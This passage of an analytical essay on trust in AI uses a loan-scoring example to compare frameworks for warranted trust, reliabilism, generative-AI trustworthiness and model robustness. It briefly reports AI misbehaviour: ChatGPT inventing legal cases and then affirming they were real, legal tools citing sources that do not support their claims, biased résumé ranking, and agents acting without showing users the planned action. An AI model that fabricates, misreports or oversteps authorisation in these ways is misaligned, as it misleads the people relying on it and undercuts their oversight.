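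5. **Identification-based.** She and the lender share their interests so completely that each could speak for the other, as members of a small savings co-operative might.

On this account, real trust begins at the third degree. Dietz and Den Hartog call deterrence-based trust a form of distrust, because the borrower expects no goodwill and, if the penalties are certain to work, takes effectively no risk. Knowles and colleagues use the same term for confidence that laws and sanctions will keep AI trustworthy, which they do count as trust.

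The conflict disappears once we distinguish trust in the lender from trust in the law. The borrower distrusts the lender but trusts the law to restrain it. She is still vulnerable because the regulator might fail to act.

The officer's trust in the score can reach the third degree, since she can learn from experience how the score performs. It is hard to see how her trust could go further, because the relational degree requires affection on both sides and the one above it requires shared interests, which rules out a loan model. Siau and Wang suggest that a different kind of machine, a robot dog that recognises its owner and shows affection, may win trust through an emotional bond.

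### How trust changes with experience

Two officers who see the same score on their first day can trust it to different extents. Hoff and Bashir explain such differences with three layers of trust in automation, which they drew from a review of 127 studies.

*Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It is fairly stable, and Hoff and Bashir identified culture, age, gender and personality as sources of variation in it (cited in Goroza and Miller, 2025). *Situational trust* is trust at a particular time and in particular circumstances. *Trust in automated vehicles* lists weather, road conditions and the operator's self-confidence as influences on it. *Learned trust* comes from what a person knows about the system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes a split between knowledge gained before using the system and knowledge gained while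 using it.

An officer might, for instance, be inclined to trust software in general and have heard good reports of this model from another branch. She might trust it more than usual on a file from an industry she knows nothing about, because she is less sure of her own judgement. After six months, her trust in it should depend mostly on how accurate its scores have been.

Siau and Wang similarly distinguish *initial trust* from *continuous trust*. People form initial trust before they have much experience of a system. It depends on their disposition, other users' reviews, the system's image and whether they can try it out. Continuous trust depends more on whether the system is reliable, easy to use and secure, and whether its goals match the user's. Explanations matter at both stages. Siau and Wang compiled these factors from existing ideas and research, and did not run an experiment to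 compare their effects.

Initial and continuous trust roughly match the objectives of gaining and maintaining trust. Restoring trust is harder than either. Knowles and colleagues explain that people who distrust a system tend to stop using it, and so have fewer experiences that could change their minds. But Carla, the officer who follows the scores only because her bank requires it, would still be using the model if the developers fixed it, so she could notice the improvement.

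An applicant learns much less from experience. She may apply for a mortgage once in ten years, and each time she sees only her own result. Her trust therefore stays close to initial trust and depends on her temperament and the lender's reputation. Knowles and colleagues add that subjects often become aware of an AI system only when it harms them, so she may first learn of the model when the lender refuses her application.

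### The officer, the applicant and the regulator

Suppose the lender's model wrongly refused many self-employed people last year, and the lender has since set up a review board to check new versions. An officer has used the latest version for several months, an applicant is new to the lender, and the regulator must decide how closely to supervise the lender. Their trust differs on most of the five axes.

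| Axis | Loan officer | Applicant | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | User | Subject | Controller |
| Object | Technology: the score | Organisation: the lender | Structures: the review board and the rules it enforces |
| Basis | Cognitive: she has seen how accurate the scores are | Social: how the staff have treated her and people she knows | Cognitive: audits and records |
| Objective | Maintain: she should not give up on the score after one surprising result | Gain: she has no history with the lender | Restore: the lender has already failed once |
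| Impact | Epistemic: she follows good scores and questions bad ones | Instrumental for the lender, intrinsic for her | Epistemic: it inspects where problems are likely |

The applicant's last entry is divided because trust can serve different purposes for different people. The lender wants her to apply and hand over her bank statements, while she wants to stop worrying about how the lender will treat her. Her trust would serve the lender's purpose even if it were misplaced, so a rise in applications would not show that the lender deserved applicants' trust.

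Evidence about one of the three may not hold for the others. Knowles and colleagues report an experiment in which people trusted a model more, and moved their own predictions towards it, after seeing that it was accurate. Telling them it was accurate generally had no such effect. The officer can see whether the scores turn out to be right, but the applicant can only be told how accurate they are. The experiment therefore suggests that a good track record will increase the officer's trust, but that publishing it will do little to increase the applicant's.

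A study may assess explanations from the standpoint of someone other than the person who receives them. In the loan scenario of *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a bank explains an automated credit decision to an ordinary customer, but the questionnaire asked experts to assess the explanations as the bank's internal legal consultant would. Their answers could help the bank comply with the law, but they are not evidence that a customer would trust the bank more. The researchers recognised that the bank's interests might differ from the customer's but assumed that the explanations were truthful, whereas a real applicant would have to decide whether to believe the bank.

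An audit can similarly satisfy the regulator by showing that error rates are equal across groups, without showing the applicant whether anyone considered her circumstances. The officer also cannot tell from the audit whether the score is right for an unusual case.

Findings about subjects may not transfer from one kind of decision to another. Knowles and colleagues cite one study in which students thought automated university admissions fairer than human ones, and another in which people disagreed about whether a model or a human judge would be fairer in granting bail. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, people's views of how fair an automated decision is depend on the field, the task and the stakes, as well as the system's design.

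Knowles and colleagues report that people who lost trust in an algorithm also lost trust in the organisation behind it. An officer who stops believing the scores might therefore come to doubt her employer too. But researchers have to test for this link, since a result about trust in the scores alone does not establish it.

### Models that act for their users

The FAccT papers end in 2021, before AI agents that carry out tasks for their users were widely used. An applicant today might ask such an agent to compare lenders, fill in the forms and submit an application. She would then be the user of her own agent and the subject of the lender's model. The classification can cover this case as two relationships, and Knowles and colleagues already note that users can also be subjects.

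Trust is harder to describe when AI systems work in a chain. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, discuss teams of agents in which one writes the requirements for a program, another designs it and others write and test the code. A developer who approves the design without reading it closely depends on it again when another agent turns it into code. V and colleagues argue that models of trust with one trustor and one trustee do not account for this. A lender could have the same problem if one agent summarised an applicant's income and a second model scored the summary. If the summary treated a one-off payment as salary, the score could be wrong even though the scoring model had worked as intended.

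V and colleagues describe this as trust between agents, though "reliance" would be enough. The example still shows that "technology" is too broad an answer to what the officer trusts, because she may have good grounds to trust the scoring model but none to trust the system that supplies its inputs.

How much an agent does unsupervised matters too. In another of V and colleagues' examples, an agent writes a small fix for a program. If a developer reads the fix before accepting it, the main questions are whether it is correct and whether it suits the surrounding code. If the agent installs the same fix without review, the main concern is how severe a failure would be, because nobody may notice a mistake until the program breaks. Knowles and colleagues' categories don't distinguish these cases, since in both a user trusts a technology. The example shows this omission even though V and colleagues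 have not yet tested their own framework.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found signs that users care about the difference. They asked 20 computer science students to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files and send messages, and to rate it after each task on scales from 1 to 5. The students trusted the agent least when it drafted and sent an email to a professor (an average of 3.10), and this was also the task on which they most wanted it to ask permission first (4.65). They did not react the same way to a task with more at stake, checking that an assignment was ready to submit.

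Pochampally and colleagues think the reason is that an email cannot be recalled and other people see it. That is plausible, but only one task involved sending anything to another person, so something else about writing to a professor could explain the result. The students also objected when the agent acted without showing them what it was about to do, even when they rated the outcome a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret* and interpret it as a gap between ability and integrity, where integrity means respecting what the user has authorised.

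*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly distinguishes *competence trust*, which is trust that an assistant has the skills for its job, from *alignment trust*, which is trust that the assistant or its developers have the right motives. It is disputable whether an assistant can have motives, but a user can check whether it stayed within its permissions.

The classification has no axis for what the trustor expects the trustee to do. An applicant might trust her agent to compare loans but not to sign for one, or to sign only if the interest rate is below 6%. The classification's five answers would be the same in each case. Dietz and Den Hartog's formula for trust includes the missing part: "A trusts B to do X (or not to do Y), when Z pertains". For a loan model, X might be predicting defaults accurately, Y might be discriminating against women, and Z might be that the applicant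 resembles the borrowers in the training data.

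## Trust that a model will do a specified thing, and when that trust is warranted

Under Dietz and Den Hartog's formula, any statement about trust must specify what the trustor expects the trustee to do. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same idea to machine-learning models. They call the expected behaviour a *contract* and argue that all trust in AI is trust that a model will keep some contract. They also argue that this trust is warranted only if the model's real abilities cause it.

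### Risk, contracts and trust

On this account, as on the older definitions, there is no trust without risk. Dealing with the model must carry the possibility of a bad outcome, and the person must see that the outcome is both undesirable and possible. Jacovi and colleagues use credit scoring as an example. The loan officer risks approving somebody who later defaults. The applicant risks a refusal, or a higher interest rate than she deserves. They add the condition that she has a choice about using the model. Many applicants have no choice, so this account too fits loan officers better than applicants.

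A contract, written C, is any behaviour that somebody might usefully expect from the model, such as predicting loan defaults accurately or not discriminating by race. It can come from a law or from an unspoken social expectation. Contracts can also be drawn from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI. The idea comes from Hawley's account of trust as a belief about commitments. C includes the context, so "accurate for salaried applicants" and "accurate for self-employed applicants" are different contracts, and a model can satisfy one while violating the other.

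With a person H and a model M, the definitions are:

- **Trustworthiness.** M is trustworthy to C if it is capable of maintaining C.
- **Trust.** H trusts M to C if she perceives M as trustworthy to C and accepts being vulnerable to what M does.
- **Distrust.** H does not accept being vulnerable to M because she expects it to fail at C, as in Carla's case.
- **Warranted trust.** H's trust is warranted if M's trustworthiness causes it. This holds if somebody could, at least in theory, change M's ability to maintain C and H's trust would change as a result.
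- **Warranted distrust.** H's distrust is warranted if M's inability to maintain C causes it.

People trust a model in order to anticipate what it will do, but they can still anticipate wrongly, because the definition of trust doesn't require their perception to be correct.

Sociologists usually define trustworthiness by the outcome, so a trustee was trustworthy if it did not let the trustor down. Jacovi and colleagues think outcomes are a poor guide to whether a model is trustworthy. Between people, outcomes depend partly on chance, because someone who is able and willing to keep a promise may fall ill and break it. A model has no intentions and, they say, its capabilities are well defined, so people can examine them directly. That is reasonable for a loan model tested on people like its future customers, but if the developers never tested it on a particular group, nobody knows what it can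 do for that group until they see the outcomes.

### Why average accuracy can mislead

Researchers who study how to explain models often describe trust as trust that the model is correct. Jacovi and colleagues ask what such trust could mean for a model that is right only half the time. If the model chooses between two answers, it does no better than a coin flip, so it seems nobody should trust it to be correct.

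Suppose, with invented figures, that the model predicts either "will repay" or "will default" for 200 applicants.

| Applicants | Number | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Self-employed | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All | 200 | 100 | 50% |

An officer who knows only the model's overall accuracy should ignore the model. If she also knows how its accuracy differs between the two groups, she can follow it for salaried applicants and read the self-employed files herself. She could even reverse its predictions for the self-employed. Because there are only two possible answers, she would then be right for about 90 of them, and for about 180 of the 200 applicants overall. She could not do this with a coin flip, which is right about half the time in both groups.

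Both officers use the same model, but the second can tell in advance which predictions are likely to be right, perhaps because she learned from an explanation that the model treats irregular income as a sign of default. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means trusting that one has access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones, not trusting its general performance.

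This goes a little too far. If a model were right 99 times in 100 and its errors followed no discernible pattern, the officer would have good reason to trust each prediction, even though she could not pick out the wrong ones. Average accuracy may also be the right contract for the lender, which cares about total losses over thousands of loans. But the example does show that an average can be useless for judging a particular applicant.

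In *Over what range should reliabilists measure reliability?*, Buijsman discusses a similar problem, which is how wide a set of cases people should use when they judge whether a machine-learning algorithm is a reliable source. For a self-employed applicant, the model's accuracy is 50% if measured on all applicants and 10% if measured only on self-employed ones. Narrowing the set further eventually leaves too few cases to measure accuracy. The officer needs the narrowest set on which the model still has a substantial record.

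### Trusting a good model for a bad reason

Suppose a bank spends heavily on a new model and gets both accurate predictions and an elegant screen for its money. One officer trusts the model because the screen looks professional, and she has never compared a prediction with an outcome. The model is accurate, so she won't go wrong by relying on it.

Jacovi and colleagues still call her trust unwarranted, because she would trust the model just as much if the developers made its predictions worse without changing the screen. The screen's quality and the model's accuracy are related only because the same budget paid for both. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study by Ghassemi and colleagues of a medical tool whose interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly improving their accuracy.

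Miller, who helped to write the formalisation, later summarised it in a two-by-two table that labels all trust in a trustworthy model "warranted". The accompanying text adds that the trustworthiness must be the cause. Including the cause gives five cases, shown here for a model that predicts well for salaried applicants and badly for the self-employed:

| The officer's attitude | Her reason | Can the model do it? | Result |
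|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts it on salaried applicants | She has compared predictions with repayments | Yes | Warranted trust |
| Trusts it on salaried applicants | She likes the screen | Yes | Unwarranted trust that does no harm yet |
| Trusts it on self-employed applicants | She likes the screen | No | Unwarranted trust |
| Distrusts it on self-employed applicants | She has compared predictions with repayments | No | Warranted distrust |
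| Distrusts it on salaried applicants | She dislikes computers | Yes | Unwarranted distrust |

Carla's distrust is warranted because she has repeatedly seen the scores be wrong about self-employed people. Jacovi and colleagues think developers should want warranted distrust. A model that keeps every relevant contract may be too expensive to build, and an imperfect one can still be useful if people distrust it where it is unreliable.

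### Trust based on reasoning and trust based on performance

Warranted trust can come from how a model reaches its outputs, which Jacovi and colleagues call *intrinsic* trust, or from how it performs, which they call *extrinsic* trust.

Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand the model's true reasoning and that this reasoning match her prior view of good reasoning. An officer might think that missed payments should count against an applicant but that the number of commas in a covering letter should not. If she can see that the model treats them this way, she has a reason to trust it. She doesn't need to follow every detail, just as a patient who can't follow medical studies can still trust a doctor who cites respected ones.

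Each condition can fail separately. An explanation may be clear and persuasive but misdescribe what the model does. The model may be a short series of yes-or-no questions that anybody could follow, but a reader who doesn't know what good lending looks like has nothing to compare it with. An explanation can also be accurate but irrelevant to what the user wanted to know.

The two conditions do not guarantee that trust is warranted, because the user's prior view may be wrong. An officer who wrongly believes that self-employed people are bad risks will trust the model more when she sees it score them lower, and would trust it less if the developers corrected this fault. Jacovi and colleagues write that a model is more trustworthy when its reasoning matches what the user expects, but by their own definition trustworthiness depends on what the model can do, regardless of what anyone expects.

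Extrinsic trust requires a trustworthy model and a trustworthy evaluation. Ideally, only a model that can meet the contract would pass the evaluation. An accuracy requirement alone fails this standard when loan defaults are rare, because a model that predicts repayment for everyone can pass. A sound evaluation also needs data that represent the cases in question, conditions that have changed little since the data were collected, and a metric that measures what the contract specifies.

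The evidence can come from experts, from the model's use after release, or from test sets.

An expert, such as an auditor, can examine the model and report to people who could not judge it themselves. The auditor does not need to trust the model, because she may have nothing at stake if it fails. However, the officer who relies on her report has to trust her.

Data from actual use are the most realistic, but nobody can choose which cases arrive. If few self-employed people apply, the lender learns little about the contract that concerns them. The results may also be slow, since a borrower can take years to default. There are no results for the people the lender refused.

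A test set is a collection of cases with known answers. Developers can choose the cases to suit a particular contract. For example, if a model performs equally well on two large, realistic groups of people of different races, there is reason to trust that it does not discriminate by race, at least by that measure. Test sets are weaker evidence of general accuracy, because they seldom resemble the cases the model will later be used on.

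*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) is more doubtful about extrinsic trust, because the things that produce it, such as expert testimony and results on particular test sets, can in principle be present when the model is not trustworthy. A lender could tune its model to a test it had seen in advance, or hire a lenient auditor. But evaluations vary in how easily a bad model can pass them. A test on secret, recent cases from the lender's own branches is much harder for a bad model to pass than a test on a public dataset.

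### Testing whether trust is warranted

The definition of warrant suggests a three-step experiment, described by Jacovi and colleagues: measure people's trust, change the model's real trustworthiness, and measure their trust again. In an example with invented figures, researchers ask officers to judge past loans with a model's help and pay them for good decisions, so that they have something at stake. Half the officers see how each loan turned out, and the other half see only the model's screen. All of them rate their trust from 0 to 100. The researchers then secretly add random errors for some officers, cutting the model's accuracy from 90% to 70%, and later ask everybody to rate their trust again.

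| What the officers see | Model | Trust before | Trust after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Unchanged | 75 | 73 | −2 |
| Outcomes | Degraded | 75 | 50 | −25 |
| Screen only | Unchanged | 75 | 72 | −3 |
| Screen only | Degraded | 75 | 71 | −4 |

The officers with an unchanged model show how much trust drifts for other reasons, such as boredom. With this drift subtracted, damaging the model lowered trust by 23 points among officers who saw outcomes and by 1 point among the rest. The model's accuracy had much effect on trust only among the officers who saw outcomes. A single questionnaire at the start would have missed this difference, because both groups gave the same rating then.

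According to Miller, a finding that an explanation raises trust means little unless the researchers know how trustworthy the model was, because a good explanation of a bad model should lower trust. Technical knowledge does not always prevent unwarranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists developed it even though they partly understood the mathematics of the models.

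Trust can pass this test and still be badly calibrated, because it can respond to changes in the model while remaining too high or too low. Jacovi and colleagues do not discuss this weakness, and they treat warranted trust and calibrated trust as the same thing. Suppose an officer believes a model is right 90% of the time when it is right 70% of the time. When its accuracy drops to 50%, she notices and lowers her estimate to 70%. Her trust passes the test because it fell with the model's accuracy, but her estimate was 20 points too high both before and after the drop.

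The definition is also easy to satisfy, since it requires only that some change to the model could affect the person's trust. If the developers damaged the model so badly that it predicted default for everyone, even the officer who likes the screen would notice. To exclude her, the definition would have to specify how small a change she must be able to detect. This threshold should depend on the stakes. An officer who approves $200,000 loans ought to notice a smaller drop in accuracy than one who approves $2,000 loans.

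### Developers, degrees and intentions

Jacovi and colleagues set aside trust in a model's developers. They classify it as trust between people, to which their definition of warrant does not apply. They still recognise that it matters, for example because people who face discrimination may have more reason to trust tools made by teams that represent them.

This leaves out the applicant's trust in the lender. It also causes a problem for expert evidence, because an officer who relies on an auditor's report must trust the auditor, and the account gives no way to tell whether that trust is warranted. Applying the intervention test to the whole chain could repair the account. If a worse model would have led the auditor to write a less favorable report, and that report would have lowered the officer's trust, then her trust does depend on the model.

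Jacovi and colleagues' treatment of warrant as all or nothing is harder to defend. They accept that trust in general has many dimensions, and quote Robert Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally sure that it will crash on long ones. They argue that each contract is a separate dimension, and that trust in a single contract is either warranted or not. But a model can keep a contract more or less well, and in their own experiment they treat the size of the change in trust as the *level* of warranted trust. Miller suggests that a probability might represent trust better.

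*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) offers a graded alternative for individual recommendations from large language models (LLMs). A recommendation may have no support in the user's situation, support only in some more specific versions of that situation, support throughout it, or support beyond it as well. Four tiers of tests on the model's behaviour determine the grade. For instance, advice to refuse a loan might be supported only if the applicant's income had also fallen recently. A loan officer would then know to check the applicant's recent income, which they would not learn from a plain "warranted" or "unwarranted".

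Finally, Jacovi and colleagues define AI as automation to which the user attributes intent. Without that attribution, they say, she relies on it but doesn't trust it. Two officers might have the same evidence and depend on the score equally, while one thinks of it as a clever colleague and the other as a calculation. On this view, only the first officer would trust the score, and correcting her less accurate picture of it would end her trust. The requirement also conflicts with Kelp and Simion's point that people ordinarily speak of trusting their cars. The account can drop it without loss, because none of the definitions of contract, trustworthiness or warrant needs the user to attribute intent.

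### Trust based on a reliable process

Some philosophers ask whether trust in a model comes from a reliable process. They build on Alvin Goldman's *reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup could be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup is likely to be good too.

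Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations, which take far too many steps for anyone to check. They argue that a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, even though she cannot follow how it got there. Goldman did not require people to know that the process they use is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require scientists to give reasons for thinking so, and they identify four sources of such reasons:

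- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the intended mathematics. Validation compares its results with the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether different models give the same result. In one case, they compared two differently built simulations of an epidemic in Italy.
- **A history of success and failure.** The record of earlier uses counts for or against the method.
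- **Expert knowledge.** This is weak on its own, because an expert's opinion may be idiosyncratic.

Durán has since extended the theory to a broader range of algorithms. Robustness is probably less helpful for loan models than for simulations, because five models trained on the same records of mostly salaried borrowers may agree and all be wrong about the self-employed.

Each source of reasons has to be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to AI that evaluates forensic evidence, accepts occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. But a self-employed applicant could reasonably object if an algorithm's occasional errors were all about people like her.

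Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the process includes the person as well as the machine. They discuss a rescue robot whose camera display might read "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may take this as certain, while one who knows the system's limits will be more careful, so the same output can be part of a reliable process for one operator and an unreliable process for the other. They add that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the stakes, and that most users will need independent certifiers to judge reliability for them. The certifiers need to know the main design choices and the problems the developers foresaw, so even this approach requires some openness about how the system works.

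*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Ferrario, 2024) is about the reliability of the process people use to judge a system, not that of the system's algorithm. A *credence* is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the lender installs copies of its model in many branches and sets a minimum standard for them. As customers and the economy change, some copies fall below the standard. If a copy now has a 0.7 chance of meeting the standard, an officer's credence that it does is exactly right at 0.7.

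In Ferrario's account, a credence *c* is justified if it comes from a way of judging that usually gives credences within a small margin ε of the true chance *r*. Suppose three officers have credences of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.9 when *r* is 0.7. With a margin of 0.1, the first two are close enough and the third is overconfident. Ferrario also proposes a measure of how reliable the officers' way of judging is overall. One version scores each credence as 1 − |*c* − *r*|, which gives 0.95, 0.95 and 0.8, an average of 0.9. It then divides the average by 1 + ε, so that a wider margin lowers the score, which gives about 0.82. Nobody knows *r* in practice, so researchers would have to estimate it from evidence such as past malfunctions and retraining.

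Trust can be justified on a reliabilist account and still be unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' definition. This can happen if a certifier judges 98 models in 100 correctly but passes the lender's bad model by mistake. Officers who trust the model because of its certificate have formed their opinion by a reliable process, so their trust can be called justified. But the definition requires the model's trustworthiness to cause the trust, and this model isn't trustworthy.

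The officer who likes the screen is another such case. If expensive screens nearly always came with accurate models, judging models by their screens would be a reliable process, and a reliabilist would have to count her trust as justified. The causal account is a better guide here, because once sellers learn that banks choose models by their screens, they can improve the screens without improving the models. The process would then stop being reliable, and the bank might find out only after making bad loans.

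The two accounts are useful for different purposes. To find out whether an officer judged sensibly, a manager should ask how reliable the officer's method was, and should use the intervention test to find out whether the officer would notice if the model got worse.

### Relying on what a generative model writes

A loan-scoring model can have a track record because the lender can compare many of its scores with repayments. A generative model, which produces text, makes new claims each time. If it summarises an applicant's file, the loan officer cannot tell from its average accuracy whether that summary left out a debt.

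Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. They take accuracy for granted and add three conditions. *Epistemic humility* means that the system shows the user the limits of its competence in a way she can act on. *Epistemic access* means that she can inspect, question and contest the output. *Resistance to epistemic injustice* means that the system does not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are. All three must reach a level suited to the stakes, and strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another.

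In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said yes. Karnatak and colleagues count two failures of humility, because ChatGPT first gave no warning and then confirmed that the invented cases were real. Testing only its first answer would have missed the second failure.

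A tool's citations do not guarantee that its sources support its answers. Karnatak and colleagues discuss an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues of three legal research tools that link their answers to sources. The versions tested invented or misused sources in answering between 17% and 33% of queries. Some sources were real but did not support the claim, and a lawyer can discover this only by reading them.

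The condition about injustice is harder to connect with warrant. In one of Karnatak and colleagues' cases, models that matched résumés to jobs favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of comparisons between otherwise identical résumés. A recruiter should not rely on such a ranking, but that already follows from a contract to rank people by their qualifications. The condition adds more in a medical example, where five models gave fuller guidance when a question seemed to come from a doctor than when a patient described the same case. A patient who is only advised to see a professional cannot tell whether the system lacks the answer or is withholding it, so she does not know how much weight to give the reply.

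Karnatak and colleagues do not say how to measure the three conditions or where to set the thresholds. Users may also misread signals of humility. One AI system that drew its answers from a collection of about 50 reports declined to answer 40–70% of the time, and users concluded that it was not very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 reports, the system declined less than 10% of the time, and users began to read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was insufficient.

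The requirement of access is the main conflict with reliabilism. Suppose a tool's summaries are right 999 times in 1,000 across every kind of applicant, but the officer cannot see which documents a summary came from. Under Durán and Formanek's theory, she could believe a summary, while Karnatak and colleagues would say that she lacks adequate grounds. The tool's record is probably enough for her own purposes, but not for the one applicant in a thousand whose summary is wrong, because an officer who cannot trace the error to a document cannot correct it when the applicant complains.

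## Where trust can fail between the real-world goal and the running code

A lender may discover that its model works poorly for self-employed applicants but not know why. It may have collected the wrong records, chosen a poor measure of success, stopped the training too early or made a mistake in the code. *Toward a taxonomy of trust for probabilistic machine learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) divides model building into four steps so that analysts can look for the failure in each one separately.

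They study *probabilistic* machine learning, which uses probability theory to handle uncertainty, as a loan model does when it gives an applicant a 12% chance of default. They ask when informed experts can trust decisions based on such a model, because other people usually depend on experts to vouch for it. They leave out privacy and security.

### Four steps and their checks

Suppose the lender makes five-year loans, but its records show only whether each borrower defaulted in the first year. The table applies the four steps to the lender's model.

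| Step | What the lender takes on trust | Check |
|---|---|---|
| From real-world goal to data | Past borrowers are a good guide to future applicants | *Replication*: do fresh data give similar results? |
| From data to mathematical problem | Predicting first-year defaults captures what the lender cares about | *Stability*: do other reasonable models and measures lead to the same decisions? |
| From mathematical problem to algorithm | The training procedure comes close to the best solution | *Accuracy*: does the procedure find the right answer when the developers already know it? |
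| From algorithm to code | The program carries out the procedure correctly | *Reproducibility*: does the same code give identical results on the same data? |

Passing the later checks does not make up for failing an earlier one. Even if training found the best possible solution and the code had no bugs, the model would still approve people who tend to default in their third year. Tests on held-out records would not reveal the problem, because those records also stop after one year.

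Reproducibility is the narrowest of the four checks, since a program with a bug can give the same wrong answer every time. But publishing the code and data lets other people look for the bug. Broderick and colleagues admit that some of their own projects fall short of even this standard. The code that prepares the data needs checking too. NASA's sensors could detect the loss of ozone, but NASA missed it for much of the 1970s and 1980s because of an unexpected side effect of its data processing.

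### Seven trials of microcredit

Microcredit programmes make small loans in developing countries. Rachael Meager, who helped write the taxonomy, combined randomised trials from seven countries to assess whether wider access to microcredit helps people. Policymakers could use the answer to decide whether to extend microcredit elsewhere.

Meager had to take something on trust at every step. All seven trials measured business profits, but only five measured household consumption, and somebody had to decide whether a goat in rural Mexico counted as consumption or investment. The statistical model estimated average effects, which can be positive even if most people gain nothing and some lose. The algorithm that fitted the model approaches the exact answer if it runs for long enough, but usually nobody can calculate how far off it is when it stops. The code relied on Stan, a well-tested software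 package, but the scripts that use such a package can still contain mistakes.

The best way to find out whether the results hold elsewhere is to run trials in more places, which is expensive. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, propose a cheaper test that looks for the small set of data points whose removal would change the result most. If a conclusion depends on a handful of households, it may well not carry over to a new population.

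There are over a billion ways to remove four data points from 400, so trying them all at one second each would take more than 33 years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager instead give each data point a weight of 1 and calculate its influence, ψ, which is the rate at which the result changes as the weight changes. Removing a point cuts its weight to 0, so removing several changes the result by roughly minus the sum of their ψ values. To see how far an estimate could fall, an analyst removes the points with the largest positive ψ, then reruns the analysis once to confirm the effect.

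The largest trial, which covered 16,561 households in Mexico, estimated the effect of microcredit on profits at −4.5, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty from sampling) of 5.9. Removing a single household made the estimate positive, which is unsurprising because the original estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Removing 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, raised it to 7.0 with a standard error of 2.5, which is a statistically significant benefit. This is more worrying, because researchers who happened to miss those 15 households would have reported strong evidence that microcredit works.

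Statistically significant results can be fragile too. In 2008, the US state of Oregon used a lottery to offer public health insurance to low-income adults, and a study found that the winners reported better health. For one of the study's seven health measures, removing 11 people, or 0.05% of the sample, made the benefit statistically insignificant.

A larger sample would not necessarily help, because it reduces the standard error but not the effect of removing a fixed share of the sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that a programme raises profits by $2.50 on average, and that individual results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100. With 10,000 borrowers, the standard error is $1, so the average is significantly above zero. But the 100 borrowers who did best gained an average of about $269, and without them the overall average is slightly negative. With a million borrowers,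 the standard error falls to 10 cents, but removing the best 1% still makes the average slightly negative.

Meager's more elaborate model combined the seven trials, using data from all of them to estimate the effect in each, and allowed for the extreme values that are common in profits. The average effects were still sensitive to the removal of less than 1% of the data, but the estimate of how much effects varied between trials was less sensitive. Some results in other studies are much less sensitive. In a study of cash payments to poor Mexican households, reversing the sign of the effect in the last period required removing 697 observations, or 6.6%.

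The test measures the worst case, and a new population is unlikely to lack exactly the households that most affect the result. Broderick, Giordano and Meager therefore advise researchers to keep results that fail the test but treat them as less applicable to other populations. This limitation is still serious for a government that wants to extend microcredit to an eighth country.

### A forecast of the 2020 US election

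In 2020 another of the taxonomy's authors helped *The Economist* forecast the presidential election state by state. The model combined national and state polls with economic data and past results. The hardest part was modeling how states relate to each other, because polls that overstate a candidate's support in one state probably overstate it in similar ones. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs, and there was far too little data to estimate a correlation for each, so the team had to make strong assumptions.

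Before the release, the team tested the computation by generating fake polls from known settings and checking that the fitting procedure could recover those settings. It also ran the model on the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections. Some early versions produced trends that differed implausibly from state to state.

The forecast still had flaws when it went public in June. Months before election day, it gave Joe Biden a more than 90% chance of winning, which the team thought was too confident. The team then found bugs in its code and faults in how the model related the states to one another, and published an improved version with a correction note. Outside readers found problems too, because the data and code were public.

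The model called 48 of the 50 states correctly, and the popular and electoral vote margins fell within its 90% intervals. But Biden did worse than predicted in almost every state, because polls across the country were off by about 2.5 percentage points. The model allowed for such a shared error but could not predict its direction.

These failures happened at different steps. The polls were a problem with the data, the correlations were a problem with the mathematical model, and the bugs were in the code. Fixing the bugs could not have corrected the polls. Because of the shared error, the states were also not 50 independent tests, so 48 correct predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. Similarly, if a lender tests its model on 10,000 loans from a year of low unemployment, the lender learns little about how the model would do in a recession.

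### Sensitivity and robustness

Broderick and colleagues define *sensitivity* as how much a reported value changes when the analyst changes something else, such as the model or the data. *Robustness* is a judgement about whether that change is large enough to affect a decision.

Suppose the lender retrains its model without 1% of the records, and two applicants' scores rise, one from 12% to 14% and the other from 19% to 21%. The scores are equally sensitive to the missing records, but with a threshold of 20%, only the second applicant gets a different decision. If this happened to one applicant in a thousand, the lender and the applicant it refused might reasonably disagree about whether the model is robust.

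The distinction also helps in reading rankings of large language models. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing two of these choices, 0.003% of the total, changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. The ranking was extremely sensitive, but it may have been robust enough for a company choosing between the two versions, since they were nearly tied and the company would probably have lost little by picking the wrong one.

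### Why precise goals attract most of the checks

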